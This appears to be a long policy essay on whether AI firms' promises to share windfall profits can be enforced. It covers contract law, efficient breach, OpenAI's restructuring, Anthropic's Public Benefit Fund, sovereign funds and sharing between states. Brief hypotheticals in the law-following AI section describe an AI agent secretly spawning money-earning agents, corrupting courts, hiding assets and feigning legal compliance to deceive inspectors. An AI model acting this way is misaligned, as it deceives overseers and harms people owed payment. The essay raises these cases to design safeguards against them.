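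Counting the sale price as A's profit works against such a deal only if the price reflects what the division is worth, which almost nobody outside A knows. To undo the sale, the distributor would have to prove the division's value, that A acted deliberately or carelessly, and that B knowingly took part. The distributor would struggle to stop the sale beforehand, because a firm can transfer software rights instantly. English judges can reverse deals designed to cheat creditors, but only if the buyer paid far too little, so the distributor would again have to prove the division's value.

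Bridge proposed several repairs and found a weakness in nearly all of them.

| Repair | Purpose | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Let a panel of experts set the damages | Avoids judges who know little about AI | The firm would want sceptics on the panel, and would know more than any of them |
| State in the contract that a windfall is not "remote speculation" | Stops the firm from arguing the opposite | A court might strike the statement out as a penalty |
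| Have the distributor give something in return | Makes specific performance possible | The judge may still think damages are enough |
| Name specific performance as the main remedy | Shows the judge what both sides wanted | Judges guard their discretion, so this may be only a bluff |
| Promise a special class of shares instead of cash | Courts are readier to order delivery of something unique | The company's constitution and shareholders may not allow it |

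Bridge also wanted the contract to explain its purpose and to require both sides to act in good faith. English courts have long been wary of duties of good faith. The Court of Appeal had considered an express good-faith clause only once in the previous decade, and it confined that clause to two parts of the contract. So Bridge would add plain prohibitions. For example, the firm might be barred from transferring AI rights in return for shares without a day's notice, giving the distributor just enough time to seek an injunction.

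If many developers signed and loudly publicised their agreements, the British competition authority might decide that they were coordinating their business plans, and the agreements would then be void in English law. Bridge thought this unlikely, but he advised firms not to advertise that they had signed and distributors not to promise them publicity. Following this advice would remove much of the incentive to sign, since firms were supposed to gain goodwill and distributors could offer publicity in return. The version that Bova and colleagues modelled would be even harder to keep quiet, because it needs every rival to join.

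Bridge expected similar trouble in other countries whose law descends from England's, though he was unsure how far his points would apply there. A firm and a distributor could also agree to use the law of a country with more favorable rules.

### When breaking the contract is profitable

A firm might also refuse to pay because a lawsuit would cost it less. Lawyers call this "efficient breach", and Bridge thought a developer with a windfall could nearly always do it.

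Take the firm that owes $488 billion for the year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that refusing would cost it $5 billion in legal fees and that it has a 40% chance of being made to pay in the end. Its expected cost of refusing is 5 + 0.4 × 488, or about $200 billion. It comes out $288 billion ahead on average. More generally, if q is the chance that a court makes it pay, the firm gains by refusing whenever

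5 + 488q < 488

which holds for any q below about 99%. A court that enforced such contracts 19 times out of 20 would not be reliable enough.

The threshold is so high because the example assumes that a firm that loses in court owes only what it already owed. The table adds two further costs. The firm loses $100 billion in business and staff if it refuses to pay, whoever wins the case, and a rule doubles its debt if it loses in court.

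| Cost of refusing | Expected cost at a 40% chance | Firm pays if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|
| Fees and the debt only | $200 billion | 99% |
| Plus lost business and staff | $300 billion | 78% |
| Plus a doubled debt | $395 billion | 49% |
| Plus both | $495 billion | 39% |

At a 40% chance of enforcement, the firm pays only in the last row. Neither extra cost is easy to count on. An English judge might well strike out a doubled debt, because English law bars penalties for breach that are out of all proportion to the injured side's interests. Losing business and staff would matter little to a firm that had no serious rivals and used AI to do the work.

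Making the loser pay the winner's lawyers would hardly deter the firm. If that added $5 billion to the cost of losing, the threshold would fall only from 99% to 98%. The rule would mainly help the distributor afford to sue. Whether the court adds interest matters more. If the case took ten years and the court added none, a firm that discounted future payments by 10% a year would expect even certain defeat to cost only about $170 billion in present value, plus fees.

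The 40% chance is pessimistic for an overdue debt that the firm's own accounts confirm. In a court that works normally, the chance might be 97%, and the firm would gain less than $10 billion by refusing to pay. Even a modest loss of reputation would outweigh that gain. So the danger is greatest where the contract has a loophole or the firm has power over the court, and smallest in a plain dispute over an unpaid bill.

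### AI agents that refuse to break the law

Leike's critique helped lead O'Keefe to another idea, building respect for the law into the AI itself. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that the law require AI agents in high-stakes work to refuse illegal orders, even from their owners. They define an AI agent as a system that can do whatever a human expert can do at a computer. They contrast law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which would break the law for their owners whenever they expected to get away with it. They think the case for the requirement is strongest in government, where anyone who wanted to use an agent might first have to show that it follows the law.

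O'Keefe had earlier applied the idea to a deal much like the Windfall Clause. In *Law-Following AI 3*, two leading developers, X and Y, consider splitting their profits so that neither has to rush. X fears that Y will tell its AI to enrich Y's shareholders. The AI could set up a second agent that earned money in secret and sent it directly to them. Since the money would never pass through Y, X could hardly claim a share of it. The AI might also corrupt the courts before X could sue.

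O'Keefe's solution is a set of terms that both firms would accept:

- All their advanced agents must follow the law, and a neutral inspector sworn to secrecy may check them.
- Both firms instruct their agents to treat themselves as bound by the deal.
- Neither firm uses AI in a dispute unless the other has free and equal access to it.
- If a term is unclear, everyone follows the stricter reading.

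He thought that even this agreement would probably not be watertight, but that X would have much better reason to sign it.

Agents would need the instruction to treat the deal as binding, because breaking a contract is not usually a crime. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and their co-authors are unsure which laws agents should have to follow, but they give priority to criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law, and don't mention contracts. An agent that obeyed only those laws would refuse to bribe a judge, but it might still search the Windfall Clause for loopholes, drag out the lawsuit, or plan a lawful sale to firm B. In the example above, law-following agents would raise the 40% chance of enforcement if corruption was keeping it low, but would do little if the cause was loopholes.

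Law-following AI agents could help more after a verdict. Once a court has ordered a firm to pay, the firm would need someone to hide its money, which would generally be illegal. Employees asked to do this sometimes refuse or talk to the police. Replacing them with AI agents that obey illegal orders would remove that protection, and law-following agents would restore it.

An agent might also follow the wording of the law while defeating its purpose. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) leaves open how to get AI systems to respect both, and warns that laws written for people may not restrain AI that works at superhuman speed and scale. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, objects that unless someone can verify compliance, the scheme will reward systems that only appear to obey the law. A dominant firm would train its own agents, and an inspector would have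 to understand them well enough to detect feigned compliance. Recipients would therefore need the inspector in place while the firm still had a reason to let one in.

### A legislature can cancel the contract

Law-following agents and honest judges would obey a new law that cancelled the Windfall Clause. Bridge noted that the British Parliament can make any law. It could declare the contract unlawful or transfer the firm's assets to the Crown, leaving the distributor with nothing to enforce. American law offers somewhat more protection. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that if the US government took over shares in AI companies, the owners could sue for compensation, and a distributor might try a similar argument about its contract.

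A recent dispute over a government contract shows how hard it is to guard against changes in the law. OpenAI apparently believed that its contract with the US government would hold officials to the standards in force at signing, even if the law later changed. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) argues that this is a mistake, because the contract allows "lawful purposes" and American courts would take that to mean whatever is lawful when the government uses the system. If so, one of the richest AI companies misjudged its own contract, and a distributor drafting on a small budget could easily do the same.

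The government of the firm's home country would also have a motive to cancel the debt, because the clause sends much of the money abroad, to people who can't vote in its elections. Suppose the firm owes the distributor $488 billion, and the government offers to cancel the debt in return for a new tax of $300 billion. The firm saves $188 billion, the government has $300 billion to spend on its voters, and the loss falls mostly on foreigners. The firm and the government could both present this as a victory for democracy over a private contract, and they would be partly right, since an elected parliament has a better claim to decide on taxes than a company and a charity do.

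O'Keefe and colleagues suggest setting up distributors in several countries, so that if one government seized its local fund, the firm could send the money to the others. That would protect payments after they left the firm, but it would not help if the firm's own government told it to stop paying.

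## Shares and public funds in place of cash promises

A firm that signed the Windfall Clause would have to decide every year whether to pay. It could instead give recipients shares now, while the windfall was still uncertain. The landlord could do the same by putting a tenth of his building in the tenant's name before she moved out. Her tenth would then gain value if the building did.

A share is harder to withdraw than a promise of cash. A firm can break a cash promise by not paying, and the recipient then has to go to court. To take back a share, the firm would have to cancel property the shareholder already owns. English judges are also more willing to enforce a duty to deliver unique shares than a duty to pay money, as Bridge noted.

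Shares also give recipients allies, because shares of the same class carry the same rights and a firm can't skip the recipients' dividend without skipping everyone else's. If pension funds, employees and other technology companies own most of the class, the firm would have to cheat all of them to cheat the recipients. L in the payment rule then includes whatever those shareholders could do to the firm. Recipients lose this protection if the firm creates a special class for them alone.

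All this assumes that courts still enforce property rights. A firm strong enough to ignore a judge could ignore its share register too.

### How to empty a share

Recipients can keep every share they received and still lose most of the value, most simply through dilution. If they own 5 of a firm's 100 shares and the firm issues another 20, their stake falls from 5% to about 4.2%.

Whether this makes the original recipients poorer depends on what the new owners paid. If they paid $1 billion a share, the firm is now worth $120 billion, and 4.2% of that is still $5 billion. If the firm gave the new shares to its executives, it is still worth $100 billion and the original recipients have lost more than $800 million. Their voting power shrinks whether or not the new owners paid. If the firm gave away new shares ten times, increasing the total number by 20% each time, the original recipients' 5%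 would fall to 0.8%.

A firm may also pay no dividends, since its directors normally decide this. Apple paid none between 1995 and 2012, which did little harm to its shareholders because they could sell their shares at a rising price. Going without dividends would matter a great deal to recipients who weren't allowed to sell. An AI developer could spend all its profits on new models for decades, which is also how a firm could avoid payments under the Windfall Clause.

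Insiders can move value to another company, a practice economists call "tunnelling". Imagine a founder who owns 20% of an AI firm and all of a second company. He gets the firm to sell the second company a model worth $50 billion for $10 billion. He loses $8 billion as a shareholder in the firm but gains $40 billion as the second company's owner. Recipients with 5% of the firm lose $2 billion. Shares do protect against the escape that worried Bridge, in which firm A sells a division for shares in firm B and passes those on to its shareholders. Recipients who owned part of A would get their portion of the B shares.

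Delaware courts can make a controlling owner prove that a deal between the owner and the company was fair. But in 2025 the state's legislature made it easier for such deals to avoid that test, partly to stop companies from moving to other states. Delaware also lets majority owners merge a firm into a company of their own and buy out everyone else for cash. The minority owners can ask a judge to set a fair price, but if the buyout happens shortly before a windfall, the judge has to value technology that only the majority owners understand.

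*Non-voting shares* carry a claim on a company's value but no vote on its decisions. Their owners can usually still sue or sell, but they can't vote against the directors who approve these moves. A vote would give modest protection to someone with 5%, since it would matter mainly when other shareholders were unhappy too.

### OpenAI's limit on profits

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind and withdrew it before any large payment was due. It started as a nonprofit in 2015, but by 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it set up a company under the nonprofit's control and sold stakes to investors. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later investors. Once all investors had reached their limits, any further profit would go to the nonprofit,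 whose mission was to benefit humanity.

OpenAI loosened the cap before abandoning it. The Economist reported in 2023 that the limit would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a limit of 100 times the investment would grow to about 620 times after ten years and 3,800 times after twenty.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit would receive some of these shares but lose control. Former employees, charities and Elon Musk objected. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control but dropped the cap on investors' returns. Altman told staff that a cap had made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong AI companies. He also faced pressure from SoftBank, a Japanese investment group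 that had reserved the right to cut its funding by billions of dollars if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year.

The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, then worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant, which gave it the right to more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

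Whether the nonprofit got a good deal depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. The table uses an invented figure of $2 trillion for the total that investors and employees could have received before reaching their limits. It assumes that the nonprofit would have received nothing until those limits were reached, and it leaves out the warrant.

| Total OpenAI ever pays its owners | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
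|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $2.7 trillion | $700 billion | $700 billion |
| $20 trillion | $18 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

The shares are worth more than the cap if OpenAI does very well but doesn't make a windfall, and the Foundation can spend some of the money now. It soon announced $25 billion for health research and for protecting society against AI's risks. The cap was meant for a windfall and would have been worth far more in that case, though the warrant would make up part of the difference.

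The two attorneys general could intervene because American states supervise charities. They let the restructuring go ahead on several conditions:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission and not the shareholders' profits.
- A safety committee of the Foundation can stop the release of a model.
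- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors must not also be directors of the company.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware did not make OpenAI restore its profit cap. But without them the nonprofit would probably have lost control of the company, which shows that an external check can work against one of the world's most valuable private companies. The attorneys general answer to the voters of their own states, however, and most of the people OpenAI had promised to benefit could neither vote for them nor bring a case themselves.

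OpenAI's cap on investors' profits was an agreement between the company, its investors and a nonprofit, and they could change it without asking anyone else. The nonprofit was supposed to represent humanity, but its directors also ran the company. When OpenAI needed capital, investors could withhold it, which gave them leverage that the future recipients lacked. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted an independent distributor for the Windfall Clause. That would help, provided that any change required the distributor's consent and the distributor would lose money by consenting.

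### Anthropic's fund

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published on 18 October, committed 5% of the company's shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, "subject to stockholder approval". It said the Fund might make large donations to charities or "direct distributions to specific populations". Eight days later, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company must publish before selling shares to the public. According to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), the filing reported that Anthropic had already put 846,840,960 shares into the Fund. Token Runner found no mention of a stockholder vote in the filing and could not confirm that one had taken place.

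So the Fund had its shares before Anthropic went public in November. They were worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83, and about $75 billion at the 20 November closing price of $88.91 (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

The listing also diluted them. By Zinner's totals, Anthropic sold roughly 1.4 billion new shares to the public and to seven companies. It had about 17 billion shares in June, counting options and similar rights, so the sale alone would reduce a 5% stake to about 4.6%. The Fund lost no money from this dilution, because the buyers paid the market price and their cash now belongs to a company in which the Fund has a stake.

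The larger difficulty is that Anthropic still owns the Fund, a limited-liability company, and so hasn't given the shares to anyone else. Anthropic's accounts don't count the shares as outstanding while the Fund holds them. According to the filing, as quoted by Token Runner, Anthropic's board decides all payouts until it approves a governance structure. The Fund may also sell or transfer the shares. The same board could presumably close the Fund and cancel the shares, and no outsider would lose anything they owned.

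Anthropic said it chose this form for "adjustability between different forms of giving". This is reasonable when nobody knows how AI will affect workers or who will need help, but recipients would feel safer if Anthropic had less freedom to adjust.

The Fund can also grow through optional 2% additions, which Anthropic ties to each 50% rise in the share price from the previous milestone, starting with the offer price. The first three milestones are therefore $124.50, about $187 and about $280. The price has to close above the milestone on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days, so the first addition could hardly come before spring 2027. If the price rose tenfold, it would pass five milestones and the stake could reach about 15%.

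Like the Windfall Clause, this schedule would give away a larger share as the company grew richer, and it would more than offset ordinary dilution. But Anthropic's directors would decide on each addition just when refusing would let them keep the most, and they could refuse without breaking a contract.

Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their shares, and about half its employees pledge some of theirs, which the company matches. Anthropic expects these donations and the Fund together to devote roughly 20% of its shares to the public good. It spent $541 million on the matching programme in 2025, so some of this giving is already happening. But the founders' pledges depend on seven people and are little guide to what the company would do after they left.

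### Who controls Anthropic's board

The board controls the Fund, so it matters to recipients who chooses the directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, generally elects a majority of them, four out of seven according to Zinner. The sitting trustees choose new trustees. Shareholders elect the other three directors, but a single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of that vote. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and he expects the founders to run the company indefinitely.

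The Trust is a stronger safeguard than most companies have, since its trustees don't get richer if the Fund gives away less. But recipients can't choose the trustees or take them to court. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original arrangement, in which the parties who can enforce the Trust agreement are the company and groups of large, long-standing stockholders.

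Delaware law gives outsiders one limited way to challenge a public benefit corporation, which is to buy shares and sue. Shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue its directors for failing to weigh the public benefit if they together own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $88.91 a share, a charity could qualify by buying about 22,500 shares. It would probably lose, because judges defer to directors who were well informed and had no personal interest in the decision. Under the same law, directors owe no duty to the people the company's public purpose is meant to help.

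The Fund owns Class N shares, which carry no vote. Amazon and Google also own Class N shares, so Anthropic couldn't withhold a dividend from that class without offending two of its largest investors. But suppliers that own these shares also have contracts to protect them, and the Fund's future recipients don't. Zinner describes contracts that set out when the suppliers must provide financing and what happens if Anthropic doesn't pay its rent.

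Anthropic could fix much of this without giving away anything more. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when their owner transfers them to an unaffiliated outsider. If the Fund gave its stake to an independent charity, the charity would own the shares and could vote them and sue. The founders would still outvote it, but Anthropic's board could no longer decide to take the stake back.

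### Stakes for the American public

Several politicians and companies have proposed giving shares to the US government instead. OpenAI reportedly offered the government 5% of the company in 2026, but does not appear to have published terms. President Trump told reporters in June that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would make the public "a partner" in the industry, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Vice President Vance said that Trump supported giving Americans a stake in AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware.

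An earlier deal suggests that such a stake might bring little control. In August 2025 the Trump administration turned government grants to the chipmaker Intel into a stake of about 10%. The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A similar deal with OpenAI would give the government a claim on the company's value but hardly any say in its decisions, though it could still regulate the company.

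Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to have voting power in AI companies as well as money from them. Under his bill, as Roll Call describes it, any AI company with yearly sales above $200 million would pay a one-time tax of half its stock. Companies would have to separate their AI business from any other businesses, and the bill has rules to stop firms from moving abroad to escape the tax. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, presents the bill as a way to give Americans control over AI's future. The president would nominate the fund's seven commissioners and the Senate would confirm them. They would vote the shares "to block decisions that hurt" Americans, in words quoted by Newsday. Sanders said he goes further than Altman because he wants the public to be able to "stand up and say no". Roll Call described the bill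 as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

The table compares these proposals with the two existing arrangements. Some entries for the government stakes are inferences, because nobody has settled the terms.

| Arrangement | Who owns the shares | Who votes them | Who can undo it | Who can sue | Do foreigners gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | A nonprofit | The nonprofit, which also appoints the directors | OpenAI and the nonprofit, after notice to two states | State attorneys general | Yes, if it funds work that helps them |
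| Anthropic's Fund | Anthropic's own subsidiary | Nobody | Anthropic's board | Some shareholders, on narrow grounds | Only if the board chooses |
| OpenAI's reported offer | The US government | Depends on the deal | OpenAI until it signs, then the government | The government | Probably not |
| Trump's idea | The government or citizens | Undecided | Probably a later government | Whoever owns the shares | Probably not |
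| Sanders's bill | A federal fund | Seven commissioners | A later Congress | The fund | No |

Most of these arrangements leave ordinary recipients unable to sue. In the United States, paying tax generally doesn't give someone the right to challenge in court how Congress spends money. A citizen who disliked what a federal fund did with its dividends would have to vote for someone else, which a foreigner couldn't do. Foreigners with savings can buy listed shares and get the same rights as any other buyer, but this doesn't help people who need benefit sharing because they have nothing to invest.

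### What 5% would buy

A 5 percent stake in a company worth $1.75 trillion, about what Anthropic was worth at the end of its first day on the stock market, would be worth $87.5 billion. That is half of what donor governments gave in foreign aid in 2025. Divided equally, it would come to about $11 per person worldwide, or $260 per US resident.

These are single payments that would use up the whole stake. If a fund kept the shares and paid out 5% of their value each year, it could give either everyone in the world about 55 cents a year or every American about $13. A fund would need about $68 trillion to pay every American $10,000 a year at that rate. So a 5% stake in one company could finance a lot of medical research, but it couldn't replace wages unless the company became many times more valuable.

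Sanders's fund is much larger. His office estimates that it would start with about $7 trillion, and he expects a first yearly payment of about $1,000 per person. The bill would let Congress spend 5% of the fund's average market value each year, which at the start would be $350 billion.

The fund might not have that money. According to Roll Call, it could not sell its shares, so Sanders expects the companies' dividends to cover the payments, though he acknowledges that many AI firms aren't profitable yet. Mowshowitz, for example, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin at 11%, which means a profit of about $7 billion a year. If the fund owned half of a $1.75 trillion company and needed annual dividends equal to 5% of its stake's value, the company would have to pay all its owners $87.5 billion a year, about twelve times that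 profit. Unless profits rise enormously, the fund would have to pay out much less or find the money elsewhere.

Half the shares might not bring half the votes either. The bill came out months before Anthropic's founders received their special share, and under the company's present rules, half the ordinary shares would carry only about a quarter of the general vote. The founders would still choose three directors and the Trust four, so the commissioners couldn't elect a director by themselves. Tom's Hardware reports that the commission is meant to control 50% of the voting shares, but to have that much influence at Anthropic, it would need a law that overrode the company's charter.

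### A public fund or a vote for everyone

A *sovereign automation fund* would extend public ownership beyond a few AI developers. The state would acquire a large holding in the companies that own AI and robots, and would pay its citizens a regular dividend, somewhat as Alaska does with oil money. As machines took over more work, income would move from wages to profits, and citizens would receive part of those profits through the fund. The fund could invest across the whole economy, so people wouldn't have to guess which AI company would win.

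Such a fund has to solve the commitment problem twice, because the companies have to keep paying the state and the state has to keep paying its people. A government could use its shareholder votes to make the companies pay dividends. But those votes don't make the government pay its people, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about people who live on cheques from a state that no longer needs their taxes. A government with half the votes in every leading AI company would also control the army and the most capable technology, so if it ignored its voters, there might be no strong company left to resist it.

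Ownership could also weaken the government as a regulator. If delaying a dangerous model reduced the value of its $7 trillion fund by a tenth, the government would lose $700 billion on paper and might have to cut the dividend, perhaps just before an election. Sanders expects the opposite, that commissioners with votes would stop harmful projects that regulators can't. The same fund could have either effect, depending on who is president.

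An alternative is to give each person a direct vote in the companies that they cannot sell, borrow against or lose. Banning sales would keep the votes spread out, because poor people tend to sell shares when they are free to, as many Russians did with their privatisation vouchers in the 1990s. Instead of trusting the state to keep passing on money from a fund, people could elect directors who would pay it to them, much as the newly enfranchised poor in Acemoglu and Robinson's model could set the tax themselves.

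Companies can separate voting rights from claims on profits. Anthropic has created three classes of stock that carry votes but no claim on profits, one each for its trustees, founders and employees. The employees' class votes only on certain matters. Anthropic's Fund currently has a claim on value but no vote. The company could design a similar class of voting stock for the public, with a veto over a few decisions, such as reducing the Fund's stake.

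Votes alone would give people no income, and a person with one vote among millions has little reason to study a company's accounts. Most would ignore the election or follow advice, which would give considerable power to whoever advised them. Insiders could also move the valuable technology to a new company in which the public had no votes. A fund with a professional staff would be more likely to notice this and sue. The two designs therefore combine fairly well, with the fund holding the shares and citizens directly electing its managers.

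Going this far would raise the legal difficulties that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to avoid with non-voting shares, and owners would claim compensation. Paying them in full for $7 trillion of shares would defeat the purpose. Sanders calls his measure a tax, presumably to avoid paying compensation, but a tax could be challenged on other grounds. The US Constitution requires some federal taxes, but not taxes on income, to be divided among the states by population. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court declined to decide whether Congress may tax the rise in value of property that the owner hasn't sold. A company could argue that a tax on half its stock is not a tax on income.

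A voluntary gift avoids both problems because the owners have agreed to it, but owners are unlikely to give away half of their company. Voluntary offers have been around 5%.

Giving everyone in the world an equal vote would also put foreigners in charge of America's leading AI companies, because about 96% of people live outside the US. The US government already reviews foreign investments for threats to national security and can block them, and it would almost certainly block this one.

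## Promises between states: what can be taken back and what could bind the holder

People outside the leading AI countries may need their own governments to negotiate a share of the gains for them. Kenya's government can bargain with the United States, but no court can make the United States pay. A recipient government therefore needs to know what it would still have if the holder changed its mind.

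### How quickly each benefit could disappear

Dennis and colleagues discuss many ways states could share with each other. States could share development resources by pooling computing power, as European countries pool money for particle physics at CERN, or by paying for cloud computing and training engineers abroad. They could share access by subsidising the use of AI systems or supporting models that anyone can download. They could share money by taxing AI profits and raising their foreign aid, or by buying shares in AI companies through an international fund and distributing the dividends.

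Dennis and colleagues see it as an advantage that providers of cloud computing can grant, adjust or withdraw it as needs change. A recipient might disagree. Cloud computing is a *revocable benefit*, one that the holder can stop or take back after it has begun. Benefits vary greatly in how revocable they are.

| Benefit | How the holder could end it | What the recipient would still have |
|---|---|---|
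| Use of a model over the internet | Close the accounts overnight | Whatever it had already made with the model |
| Cloud computing | Cancel the credits overnight | Its software and data, if it kept copies |
| Yearly payments | Leave them out of the next budget | The money already paid |
| One large payment | Freeze it, if it is in the holder's banks | Whatever it had spent or moved elsewhere |
| Trained engineers | Hire them away | Those who stayed |
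| Delivered chips | Seize them, disable them or stop sending new ones | Perhaps a few years of use |
| Published model weights | It can't | A working copy for good |

Companies already switch access on and off by country. In January 2025, according to Dennis and colleagues, nobody in Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Syria could officially use ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Yearly payments are a little safer, because ending them takes a political decision. But under the US Constitution, money leaves the Treasury only if Congress has passed a law to spend it, so even payments promised in a ratified treaty would depend on later votes.

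A large sum paid all at once may be even safer, depending on where the recipient keeps it. In 2022 Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves held abroad. Skills are hard to confiscate, but the people who have them may leave. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Once a developer publishes them, nobody can recall all the copies. But many recipients couldn't do much with their copy. In the foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University points out that people may still be unable to use an openly licensed system because the data, computers and expertise needed to run it are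 elsewhere. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access.

The benefits that are hardest to take back usually also transfer the most capability. A country that uses a model over the internet gets answers, while the provider can monitor its requests and refuse dangerous ones. If a country has the weights, it can remove the safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks or weapons research, and so can anyone who steals a copy. Dennis and colleagues expect states to resist sharing most strongly when AI matters most to their security, which is also when other countries would have the most to lose by going without it.

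Some benefits don't have this problem. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) point out in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that a scientific result such as a cure for cancer costs almost nothing to give to one more country. Once doctors everywhere know how to make a drug, the holder can't take that knowledge back, and most drugs would be of little use as weapons. A holder could also publish an older model without giving up its lead, although that model might soon be worth little to anyone.

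### When a gift becomes power

Some offers go beyond benefit sharing to *power-sharing*, which changes the relative strength of the giver and the recipient. Examples include handing over the weights of the most advanced model, supplying offensive weapons, and granting a veto over the next model. A veto would also give the recipient a decision right, which most promises to share the gains leave out.

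Money usually counts as a benefit, but it begins to be power when the amount is very large and the giver can't take it back. If the United States gave Kenya $1 billion a year, Kenya could build clinics, but it would have to think about next year's payment before offending Washington. If the United States gave it $1 trillion at once, in a form that nobody could freeze, Kenya could buy data centres and an air force.

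Countries can take back promised benefits, so it is hard to win a major concession with benefits alone. Suppose the United States wanted China to stop developing its most advanced AI and offered a share of American gains in return. China would have to fear that the United States would later keep both the gains and the technology, leaving China with nothing in return. China might demand something the United States couldn't take back, and the United States might refuse because this would strengthen a rival.

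A weaker state faces the same difficulty with less room to bargain. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a lagging country might invest less in its own AI if it trusted the leader to share. Like the tenant, it would then give up its programme first and collect the benefits later. It could limit the danger by taking steps it can undo, such as pausing its research while keeping the staff and chips.

Even close allies would have to decide whether each of them holds a copy of a shared AI model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies build frontier AI together with companies. People in the partner countries might use the finished model through a central service, or partners might get copies of the weights, which could make the model faster and more efficient to use. But the project also has to be secure against foreign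 spies, and each copy would give them another target.

A technical compromise may be possible. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines AI chips with built-in devices that enforce rules on how owners use the chips. The leading state could put its model on another state's chips with no way to take it back. The other state could use the model in complete privacy but couldn't extract the weights or remove the safeguards, so the leading state would have less reason to fear sharing it.

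These chips don't exist yet and could take several years to develop. They might also make recipients less secure, since a chip that needs an operating licence stops working when the licence is withheld. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers giving each bloc of states the ability to disable much of the others' computing power, so that states that fell behind could press the leader to slow down or share. If the holder alone had this ability, it could disable chips it had delivered years ago as easily as it could close an internet account.

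### Withdrawal as a threat

If the holder can withdraw a benefit, it can also use that benefit to make threats. Dennis and colleagues describe two ways a leading AI state could exploit this. It could restrict trade in a technology that would otherwise have spread through ordinary sales, then offer to relax the restrictions in return for a deal that mainly protected its lead. Or it could offer good terms at first, wait until another country relied on its AI for growth and public services, then threaten to cut off access unless that country changed its policies.

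Suppose, with invented numbers, that a foreign AI system saves a country's health service $1 billion a year. The health service lays off the staff who used to do the work, and rebuilding its old system would cost $4 billion. After two years, the holder threatens to cut off the AI. The country would lose the next year's saving and have to pay for rebuilding, so it might give up almost $5 billion in a trade deal to keep the AI, even though it had gained only $2 billion from the gift by then.

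The holder need not have planned any of this. The government that first shared the system may have been generous, and a later one may notice how much other countries now depend on it. Dennis and colleagues also warn that if a holder broke its promise, even without making further demands, it could leave countries that had planned around the benefits more vulnerable than before.

Terms that the holder sets at the start can have a similar effect. A country might get cheap computing on condition that it uses only the holder's cloud services or builds no competing models. Safety conditions are harder to object to. Adan and colleagues make preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities one of the three pillars of their framework, alongside redistributing money and transferring technology. A recipient may agree that nobody should build AI that helps terrorists make a virus, but inspections and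 chip monitoring equipment may still leave it less free to use AI for its own purposes.

### A promise not to destroy a rival

The most careful study of how a state might bind itself, Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), concerns a promise not to "trample" other states, meaning to end their existence as independent states. This is a much larger promise than one to pay. The paper considers an America whose AI gives it a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that it could get its way against all others and keep doing so. Patell and Guest are unsure whether such a lead is possible, partly because America would have to make even nuclear retaliation tolerable. But rivals who feared being trampled might attack before America gained that lead. This is Powell's commitment problem, with AI causing the shift in power.

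Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would hold back. One of the two main obstacles they see is the power shift. It makes present behaviour a poor guide to future behaviour, and it weakens penalties, since a sum that seems enormous now might be trivial to a country made far richer by AI.

The other obstacle is that intentions change. New people take office, and those already there may grow more ambitious as their power grows. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival that has seen a believable signal of restraint still worries about this. Let p be the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive, c the rival's cost of fighting now, and V the rival's loss if America tramples it. The rival holds back only if

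p ≤ c/V

If a war would cost the rival 10 and trampling would cost it 100, a chance above 10% is enough to make it attack.

Both obstacles apply to a promise to pay. Suppose the United States promises yearly payments for forty years, and each of the ten presidential elections in that time has a 5% chance of producing a government that cancels them. The chance that no government cancels the payments is about 60%, even if everyone who made the promise was sincere.

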